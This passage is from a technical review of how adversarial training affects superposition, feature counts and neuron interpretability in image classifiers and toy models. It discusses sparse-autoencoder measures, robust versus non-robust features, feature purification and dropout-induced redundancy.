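Each column of the second matrix is one entry in a dictionary of directions, and z gives the amount of each entry. The autoencoder is trained on its own, after the network, to minimise

$$\|a-a'\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total amount of all entries, so that only a few are active at once.

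If only feature 2 is active in the layer with five features around a circle, with a value of 0.8, the two neurons have activations of 0.25 and 0.76. A dictionary with one entry for each neuron would rebuild this pattern with entry activations that sum to 1.01. A single entry pointing in the direction of feature 2 would need an activation of only 0.80. The penalty is lower for the single entry, so over many inputs the dictionary should learn the five features instead of the two neurons. Some versions (TopK) have no penalty and keep only the k largest entry activations for each input.

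An autoencoder's dictionary isn't a definitive list of features. It can split one feature into several entries if it is large and the penalty is weak, or merge several features into one entry if it is small. It can also include entries that play no part in the network's decisions.

### Reconstruction error in ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on robust ResNet18s from the collection that Salman and colleagues released in 2020. The networks had learned to classify ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 or 5. The autoencoders read the outputs of the network's four main stages and used 8, 16 or 32 dictionary entries at a time. (The stage widths that Gorton and Lewis give, from 256 to 2,048 channels, are those of a ResNet-50, so there is some doubt about which architecture they used.)

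The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately with the same number of active entries. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. A network with more superposition has more features to describe, more of them are active at once, and their overlap makes them harder to tell apart. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations first, so the robust networks' lower errors weren't just a result of smaller activations.

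They could think of no other change that would lower the error, but others are possible. If many channels rise and fall together, a few dictionary entries can describe most of the variation, whether or not the features overlap. A standard network may also respond to faint, scattered patterns in each photograph that a few entries can't capture. Adversarial training could remove those responses without reducing the number of features the network represents across all images. The lower error is decent evidence that robust activations are simpler to describe, but weaker evidence about how many features share a neuron.

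A second experiment counted the active dictionary entries on clean and attacked images. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. In the first stage, both attacks raised it from 33 to about 42. Gorton and Lewis had predicted an increase, because an attacker who exploits overlap should disturb many features at once. The increase under PGD fits their prediction, but any successful attack has to create evidence for a wrong class, which could activate extra features even in a network without overlap.

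They acknowledge that nobody can yet change superposition directly in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. Their experiments in both directions therefore apply only to the toy models.

### Counting effective features

In December 2025, Bereska and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a network uses the dictionary entries instead of how accurately those entries rebuild the activations. Their feature count, F, is the effective number of entries, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the entries' shares of the total activation across all samples. They then divide F by the number of neurons. In a convolutional layer, they treat each channel as a neuron and each image position as a separate sample, so an edge detector that is active at fifty positions counts as one feature.

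Entries with a small share of the activation add little to F. If ten entries have 9% of the activation each and a hundred others have 0.1% each, F is about 17, not 110. Using F avoids having to choose how active an entry must be to count. A network can also gain effective features just by using the same features more evenly.

The method was tested on 100 toy models trained to compress 20 features into five neurons, with sparsities from almost 0 to almost 1. Superposition calculated directly from the weights had a correlation of 0.94 with estimates from an autoencoder given only the activations. The sum of squared weights failed the same test. Applied to the autoencoder's weights, it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the correct values were between 1 and 4.

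A correlation of 0.94 shows that the method puts toy models in nearly the right order, but not that the counts themselves are right. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the counts only to compare networks measured in the same way. They also checked the method on a small network that learned an artificial logic task. As the dictionary grew, the count levelled off if λ was at least 0.1 but kept growing if λ was 0.01. Their experiments on robust networks used 0.1, at the edge of the reliable range.

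The strength of the penalty also affects comparisons between robust and standard networks. The entries' shares don't depend on the scale of the activations, but the autoencoder's training does. Reconstruction error grows with the square of the activations, while the penalty grows in proportion to them, so halving all the activations has the same effect as doubling λ. If adversarial training changes the scale of a layer, using the same λ for both networks can by itself change the feature count, unless the researchers rescale the activations first.

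### When networks gain features and when they lose them

Bereska and colleagues trained fully connected networks (MLPs) and small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using PGD with budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They varied the difficulty by using two, three, five or all ten classes. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at widths from a quarter to twice the usual number of channels.

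They summarised each condition as a slope, which is the change in the feature count per unit of budget, divided by the count at a budget of 0. If a layer has 50 effective features after standard training and 65 after training with a budget of 0.3, the count has grown by 30% and the slope is 1. They averaged over each network's layers, giving more weight to layers with more parameters.

Harder tasks led to lower slopes of effective feature count against adversarial budget. With two classes, robust networks had up to twice as many effective features as standard ones. With ten classes they had up to 60% fewer, especially in the early layers. With three, the count often rose at a budget of 0.1, then fell by the time the budget reached 0.3. On average, the slope fell by 0.745 (standard error 0.122) for each step from two classes to three, five and ten. Over the full budget of 0.3, the three steps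 together lower the count by about 67% of its starting value. Slopes were about 1.5 lower for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST, but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

Wider networks had higher slopes. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with eight neurons or filters lost features on every version of MNIST, while those with 512 neurons or 64 filters gained features even with all ten classes. The slope rose by 0.220 (standard error 0.037) per unit of log width.

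In ResNet-18 the slope rose by 31 per unit of log width, or about 21 for each doubling, though this trend is based on only four widths. At a quarter of the usual width, adversarial training hardly changed the average count, and at double width the slope was close to 80. Over a budget of 0.3, a slope of 80 would mean 25 times as many features, but the largest reported increase in any layer is fourfold, so the budgets for ResNet-18 were probably much smaller. At the usual 8/255, that slope would mean about 3.5 times as many features.

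Within a single ResNet-18 of the usual width, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, middle layers stayed about the same, and late layers gained up to three times their original number. In the narrowest version, the late layers' gains disappeared and the early layers' losses were smaller. Bereska and colleagues suggest that early layers have to discard features because tiny perturbations easily disturb the simple patterns they detect, while late layers can safely add some.

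They explain the whole pattern by capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, which they call the abundance regime. A network that already needs all its capacity has to use fewer features, which they call the scarcity regime. Gavrikov and Keuper explained the lower filter sparsity of large robust networks in much the same way.

Some of the losses may have occurred because the narrow networks failed to learn the task. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained with PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image, which doesn't require many features. Eight neurons are very few for MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, so it would help to know how accurate the narrow networks were when their feature counts fell. This objection doesn't apply to the gains in wide networks, which are the more surprising result.

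The capacity account doesn't explain some results. MLPs with two classes occasionally had fewer features than those with three, and the evidence from MLPs was generally weaker (p ≈ 0.09, compared with p < 0.02 for convolutional networks). The early losses were largest in the first layer of MLPs but in the second layer of convolutional networks, and the reason is unknown.

### Why the two studies disagree

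The studies differ in nearly every respect that could matter.

| | Gorton and Lewis, toy models | Gorton and Lewis, ResNet18 | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Squared weights per neuron | Autoencoder error with a fixed number of active entries | Effective number of autoencoder features |
| Task | Recover 100 features from 20 neurons | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 2 to 10 classes |
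| Width | Fixed | Fixed | Varied |
| Attack norm | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | Apparently ℓ∞ |
| After adversarial training | Fewer features per neuron | Lower error | Fewer or more features |

The difference in tasks alone could explain the conflict. The toy models have five features competing for every neuron, so they lack capacity unless they ignore most of the features. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10. Bereska and colleagues would expect robust networks to lose features in both settings, and Gorton and Lewis found signs of a loss in both. The gains appeared in wide networks trained on easy tasks, a combination Gorton and Lewis didn't test.

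The measures could also disagree about a single network. Suppose that a standard network uses 100 features equally often, with ten active on any image, and a robust one uses 200, with five active on any image. The effective number doubles, but the error of an autoencoder limited to eight active entries falls, because eight entries are enough to describe five active features but not ten. Superposition has then decreased according to the error but increased according to the effective number.

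An increase in effective features isn't always an increase in superposition. Bereska and colleagues report counts relative to the standard network, so a doubling could mean that a wide network went from 0.3 effective features per neuron to 0.6, which still leaves enough neurons for every feature to have its own. This may be common in the abundance regime, since a network with 512 neurons needs few features to tell two digits apart.

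To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers could train ResNet-18s of several widths on ImageNet, against attacks in both norms, and apply both measures to each network. Bereska and colleagues also suggest training one autoencoder on a standard and a robust network together, which would show whether the extra features are new or variants of the old ones.

### Features per neuron and interpretable units

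More features per neuron should make single neurons harder to interpret on average, but only once there are more features than neurons. Even then, the average doesn't determine how the features are divided among the neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a version of the toy model that also has a ReLU on its hidden neurons, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. It had ten features and five neurons. At moderate sparsity it represented six of the features, an average of 1.2 per neuron. Three neurons were perfectly clear, with one feature each, and the other two shared the remaining three features.

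At very high sparsity, the model represented each of the ten features with a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so if each feature has its own pair, each neuron responds to four features. In that case, the average of two features per neuron (ten features across five neurons) understates how hard it is to interpret neurons one at a time.

The number of features a network represents can fall while its units become harder to interpret. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout lowered the effective number of features by up to half. Earlier work had shown that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because a feature must be encoded in several neurons to remain available when some are switched off. Bereska and colleagues think that these copies leave less room for other features. If adversarial training spread features over units in the same way, it could reduce superposition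 while making features more diffuse and the network harder to interpret.

A lower feature count also can't explain why robust networks often look more interpretable. Bereska and colleagues argue that if it did, adversarial training would always reduce the number of features, which it doesn't. They suggest that wide robust networks may replace features people can't recognise with richer, recognisable ones, or that only networks short of capacity become easier to interpret. These explanations are still guesses, because neither group tested how well people understood the units.

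A preprint on a language model suggests that using fewer features doesn't necessarily make a whole computation simpler, either. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training GPT-2 Small with and without attacks on its word representations, then tested the resulting robust and standard versions on sentences where the model has to choose the right one of two names. The robust version used 26% fewer autoencoder features (1,196 compared with 1,612). Elimadi also looked for each version's circuit, the set of internal connections that is enough to reproduce a given share of its behaviour. Both versions needed about 1,000 connections to reproduce 85%. The robust version needed 1,000 for 90% and 2,000 for 95%, while the standard version needed 4,000 and 16,000. The standard version needed fewer at 70%, but Elimadi considers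 that share too low to count as a circuit. The circuit sizes come from a coarse grid, and this was the only task on which the two versions performed equally well.

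## How adversarial training removes weak and mixed features

Adversarial training could remove whole features that an attacker can easily reverse, or it could keep the features and clean up the weights of the units that detect them. Either change would tend to make hidden units more concentrated. Redundancy has the opposite effect because it spreads a feature over many units, which lets the feature survive damage to any one of them. Experiments on convolutional networks give some support for both changes. The main evidence for redundancy comes from networks trained with random noise rather than attacks.

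### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for every image:

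$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test. To find out whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set from CIFAR-10. For each original image, they took another image at random and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the last hidden layer of a robust network. They then gave the altered image the original's label. Anything left over from the random image had no systematic connection with that label, so only the features that the robust network used should have remained useful.

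They then trained a new network on these images in the standard way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one. The table shows accuracy in percent on the ordinary test images, clean and under ℓ2 attacks.

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
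| Standard, images matched to a robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Standard, images matched to a standard network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Standard training on the filtered images produced a partly robust network, even though the training included no adversarial examples. Vulnerability therefore depends on the features in the data as well as on the training method. But the network was far less robust than the adversarially trained one, so filtering the data does not fully replace adversarial training.

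The other experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough for a network to learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until a standard network assigned it to another class, and then labelled it as that class. A person might see a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images when the new labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class was always relabelled as the same other class, compared with 10% for guessing.

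The lower figure, from the fixed labels, is the better evidence. With random labels, the perturbation may add a small amount of the new class's robust features, and a network can get some accuracy from those. With fixed labels, the robust features still match the original class, which is never the assigned label, so relying on them would lower accuracy on ordinary images. The network must therefore have learned something useful from the perturbations.

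Some adversarial examples don't work this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed some from which a network can't learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of this kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights.

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what ℓ2 training does to non-robust features in a simple model, where each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01 (with the signs reversed for the other class). The two features are equally informative, but the attacker needs a much smaller change to reverse the faint one. The best standard classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 and 10. Robust training replaces each variance s with

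$$\frac{s}{2}+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}}$$

where λ tends to fall as the budget grows. At λ = 10, the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The faint feature goes from ten times the weight of the other to slightly less, but it does not disappear. This fits the earlier finding for linear models that ℓ2 training shrinks weak weights without setting them to zero.

None of this shows how non-robust features are distributed over hidden units. A non-robust feature could have a unit that encodes only that feature, or it could be a faint pattern in every unit's weights.

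### A faint mixture in every neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue for the faint pattern. They proved that standard training leaves a small mixture of many features in each neuron's weights and that adversarial training largely removes its effect. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Each input is x = Mz + ξ, where the d columns of M are hidden features at right angles to each other, z gives the amount of each one and ξ is noise. Only about k features are active in any input, with k below √d.
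- There are two classes. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the active features, with weights w\* of similar size, so every feature matters about equally.
- The network has one hidden layer with more neurons than there are features. Its output weights are fixed, and the neurons' thresholds rise on a set schedule.
- Adversarial training starts from the weights that standard training produced.

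After standard training, many neurons have weights of roughly this form, up to scale:

$$w_i\approx M_j+\sum_{j'\neq j}\Theta\!\left(\frac kd\right)w^*_{j'}M_{j'}$$

The neuron mainly detects feature j, but it also has a tiny weight, of the order of k/d, on every other feature. Adversarial training reduces this to approximately

$$w_i'\approx M_j$$

Suppose there are 10,000 features and 20 are active in each image, so k/d is 0.002. The mixture then has a Euclidean length of about 0.2. An image of length 1 changes the neuron's input through the mixture by only about 0.002, because it contains so few of the features and their contributions partly cancel out. A perturbation a tenth as long that contains a small amount of every feature, with signs the attacker chooses, changes the input by 0.02. The perturbation also pushes every neuron towards the same wrong class, so the small changes add up.

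The mixture builds up because gradient descent follows any direction that currently correlates with the label, and the sum of all features, each with the sign of the class it favours, always correlates slightly. Clean images barely activate the mixture, so standard training doesn't remove it. It remains even with unlimited training examples and a penalty on large weights.

This problem differs from superposition because the features do not have to overlap. They are orthogonal, and there are no more of them than input dimensions, yet the neurons still end up responding slightly to all of them.

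In the example, purifying a neuron hardly changes its direction (the cosine between the old and new weights is 0.98), but it reduces the effective number of features in the weights, calculated from their absolute values, from about 7,800 to 1. A change that looks negligible by Euclidean length can therefore make a unit's weights much sparser, at least when the components are features instead of pixels.

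The theorem proves that the weights change little overall and that the network becomes robust if training uses a good enough attack. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the mixture must at least have stopped affecting the output, but the theorem doesn't establish the exact purified form.

### Purification in AlexNet and ResNet

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same pattern in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, including AlexNet and ResNet-34. They compared each neuron's weights at random initialisation, after standard training and after further adversarial training. If their principle holds, most neurons' weights should stay similar between the two kinds of training, with a cosine similarity above about 0.8, but have little in common with their random starting values or with other neurons' weights. They report that AlexNet and ResNet-34 both fit this pattern.

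For ResNet-34, they tested one layer at a time. They froze the layers below it at weights from a robust network, reset the chosen layer and everything above it, and trained these layers first on clean images and then on attacked ones. After training on clean images, the network classified more than 80% of clean images correctly but no attacked ones, even though its lower layers were robust. After training on attacked images, it classified more than 42% of attacked images correctly.

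However, they stopped adversarial training once the network was as accurate as the original robust one, because with longer training the neurons might change too much or even swap places. The high similarity therefore shows that small changes can be enough to make a network robust, but not that adversarial training normally makes only small changes, especially since it usually starts from random weights. The starting point doesn't seem to affect accuracy, at least. Against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, ResNet-34 reached 45.7% accuracy from random weights and 46.0% from standard-trained ones.

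Their most direct evidence on sparsity comes from rebuilding 100 images as weighted sums of a network's first-layer filters, using the Lasso to keep most of the weights at zero. The reconstructions were fairly sparse with filters from a standard network and sparser with filters from a robust one. The examples they display for the robust AlexNet used, on average, about 4% of the available components or fewer. They also rebuilt adversarial perturbations from the robust filters. Perturbations made for a standard network needed more components than those made for a robust network, as the theory predicts.

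The Lasso fits its own weights, though, while a convolutional layer applies its filters to the image. An image that can be described with 4% of the components might still activate far more of them in the network. The experiment is evidence that the filters are purer, but it doesn't show that fewer hidden units are active.

The unit with the weights (3, −1, 1, −3), an edge detector mixed with an alternating pattern, is a small example of the same idea. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that synthetic images became much more recognisable after adversarial training, which fits purification, as does Chen and colleagues' finding that units in a robust AlexNet responded to slightly fewer concepts. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) still uses the dense-mixture form of the weights to explain adversarial examples. But nobody knows the true features of photographs,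 so nobody can read the mixture directly from a real network's weights.

### Strong features in few places, weak ones in many

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, adversarial training neither adds robust features nor removes non-robust ones. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, reach a different conclusion from different data. They divide each image into patches, a few of which contain the strong, robust feature of the image's class, such as a cat's ear. Many more contain the class's non-robust feature, which is weak and looks like noise to people.

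A neuron for a given class has weights of roughly A·u + B·v, where u is the robust feature and v is the non-robust one. In the simulation, each image had one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1. Early in training, each coefficient's growth rate depends on the sum of its feature's cubed patch strengths, because the activation function is cubic near zero. This sum is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so B grows faster. Once the network classifies the training images well, A grows little.

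Adversarial training begins the same way. But the attack's budget of 1.2 is larger than the non-robust feature's size of 1, so the attack can eventually cancel that feature in every patch, and B then stops growing. The attack can only reduce the robust feature from 2 to 0.8, so A keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, accuracy under attack stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then began to rise.

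Li and Li also followed networks during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They made robust and non-robust versions of the images in much the same way as Ilyas and colleagues and measured accuracy on both. Standard training mainly improved accuracy on the non-robust images, while adversarial training mainly improved it on the robust ones. This test is partly circular, because they used a standard network to define the non-robust images and a robust network to define the robust ones. Another standard network would probably do well on the non-robust images even if the theory were wrong. The proof covers only two-layer networks and one-step attacks.

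Allen-Zhu and Li attribute a network's vulnerability to a harmful combination of features that are robust individually, while Li and Li attribute it to a separate set of weak features. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues doesn't show which explanation is right, because a perturbation along the dense mixture also contains a trace of every feature that favours the target class, so a network might be able to learn from it too.

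They also have different consequences for concentration. In the patch model, adversarial training replaces one feature per class with another, so the number of features need not fall. The saliency map should become sparser because the decision depends on one patch instead of 15, but the network could still use the same number of neurons.

### Seventy features labelled in advance

Elimadi proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition because it drops non-robust features. He wanted to explain the toy-model result in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and used the same kind of model, with 100 features and 20 neurons, but decided in advance which features were robust. He picked 30 features at random to be robust and multiplied them by 6.0, then multiplied the 70 non-robust features by 0.2.

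At all four sparsity levels from 0.78 to 0.90, the robust model dropped the 70 features labelled non-robust and no others. The standard model, trained on the same kind of data, kept every feature at 0.88 and 0.90, including the faint ones, so the difference in amplitude alone can't explain the result.

But the amplitudes largely determine which features adversarial training drops. Elimadi set the budget to a tenth of the average input length. At a sparsity of 0.90, an average input has three strong features of about 5.7 each, so the budget is about 0.94, more than four times the largest possible value of a faint feature.

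By a rough calculation, keeping the faint features adds far more error under attack than dropping them does. If the features' directions all had length 1 and were spread evenly, and the ReLU made no difference, the best attack would change the output by the budget times the number of features per neuron. The squared error would then rise by about 22 with all 100 features (five per neuron) and by about 2 with only 30 (1.5 per neuron). Dropping all 70 faint features adds only about 0.25, because about seven are active at a time and each contributes less than 0.04. Dropping a single active strong feature would add about 32. So almost any pressure to represent fewer features would remove the faint ones first.

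A model can also drop features without being attacked. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, showed that in a toy model with limited capacity, the best solution ignores the least important features completely. In Elimadi's data, the non-robust features are also the unimportant ones, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. He could separate them by multiplying the error on faint features by 900, the square of 6.0/0.2. Leaving out a faint feature would then add as much to the loss as leaving out a strong one, but the attacker could still overwhelm the faint feature. If the robust model still dropped the faint features, their lack of robustness would be the likely reason.

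Elimadi also argues that the dropped features interfered more with the others, but the mathematics behind this claim has a problem. His weight matrix W has 20 rows, one per neuron, and 100 columns, one per feature, so the overlaps between features are in the 100 by 100 matrix WᵀW. The paper instead defines the interference matrix from WWᵀ, which is 20 by 20 and compares neurons, but then averages its rows over kept and dropped features. For example, with two features and one neuron, W could be (1, −1). WᵀW then gives the overlap between the features as −1, whereas WWᵀ is the single number 2, which does not measure that overlap.

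This may be only a mistake in the written formula. But the comparison would be doubtful even with the right matrix, because Elimadi scaled the directions to equal length before comparing them. A dropped feature has almost no length, so its direction may be little more than a remnant of training. The count of 70 isn't affected because it doesn't depend on the interference matrix.

The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training can discard features too weak to survive an attack, and that this reduces superposition in a small model. It doesn't show that the same process dominates in image classifiers. Bereska and colleagues found that wide networks could gain features with adversarial training, which we wouldn't expect if it simply reduced superposition by removing non-robust features.

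### Redundancy and noise inside the network

If only one unit carries a feature and dropout switches off 20% of units at random, the network loses that feature 20% of the time. If four units each carry a copy, it loses the feature only 0.16% of the time. Noise inside a network is therefore a reason to spread features across several units.

A network can also tolerate a failed neuron without copying each feature. Three neurons could carry two features a and b as a, b and a + b. If any one neuron is known to have failed, the other two still determine both features, whereas keeping two copies of each would take four neurons. The third neuron is polysemantic, but there is no superposition, since three neurons represent only two features.

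In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) conclude that moderate noise should discourage a code in which each neuron has one meaning. They compare how much information survives dropout with and without redundancy. Suppose a layer can carry information C, and dropout removes a fraction D of the neurons in each of N layers. Without redundancy, about C(1−D)^N survives. With an ideal error-correcting code, C(1−D) can pass through all the layers. For ten layers and 20% dropout, about 11% of C survives without redundancy, compared with 80% with the ideal code.

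To test this, they trained a ResNet-based autoencoder on natural images with different amounts of dropout and measured how the variation in a layer's activations was divided among its principal components. If a few components account for most of the variation, the layer uses only a small part of the available space, which they interpret as redundancy. More dropout generally concentrated the variation in fewer components. In the later layers, the pattern also came closer to what an error-correcting code would produce.

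This measure can't show whether features are spread over units. Suppose a feature varies in one neuron while a second neuron stays at zero. Rotating the code so that both neurons carry the feature equally doesn't change the share of the variation that each principal component explains. The results support greater redundancy under dropout, but the link to polysemantic neurons comes mainly from the theory. Marshall and Kirchner did not test adversarial training.

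### Why an attack differs from noise

Copies protect against dropout because the units fail independently, but they don't protect against an attack on the input. If four units have the same filter and receive the same pixels, a perturbation changes each unit, and therefore their average, by the same amount. Independent noise would partly cancel out, so averaging the four units would halve it.

Redundancy can reduce the effect of an attack if the units depend on different pixels. Averaging four units that each depend on a different pixel is like spreading a linear classifier's weight evenly over four pixels. This halves the effect of an ℓ2 attack but gives no protection against an ℓ∞ attack. Training against ℓ2 attacks might therefore encourage this kind of redundancy, while ℓ∞ training would not.

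Averaging many weak signals helps a classifier cope with random noise but leaves it vulnerable to an ℓ∞ attacker, who can reverse all of them at once, as in the toy classifier of Tsipras and colleagues. Leavitt and Morcos found a similar contrast in ResNets, where less selective units helped against random corruptions and more selective ones helped against attacks. So although dropout spreads features out, we can't assume that adversarial training does too.

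Still, adversarial training might produce some redundancy indirectly. The attack on the input disturbs the hidden layers, and if it disturbs some units much more than others, a later layer could rely on the less affected ones. This would require spare units, so it should be more common in wide networks.

### Predictions for hidden units

| Mechanism | Expected change in hidden units | Tests in convolutional networks |
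|---|---|---|
| Dropping non-robust features | Fewer features, and possibly unused units | Standard networks use non-robust features. Feature counts fall in some robust networks and rise in others |
| Purifying mixed weights | About as many units, each responding to fewer features | Weights change little and robust filters allow sparser reconstructions. Active units not counted |
| Replacing weak features with strong ones | No definite change in the number of units | Accuracy on robust and non-robust images during training |
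| Redundancy | More units per feature | Dropout concentrates the variation in fewer components. Adversarial training not tested |

Leavitt and Morcos found unused units after adversarial training. This is consistent with the network dropping features, but thresholds that block small perturbations could also leave units unused. The result of the ten-unit test by Wong and colleagues is more consistent with redundancy, but the test can't distinguish several copies of one feature from several different features.
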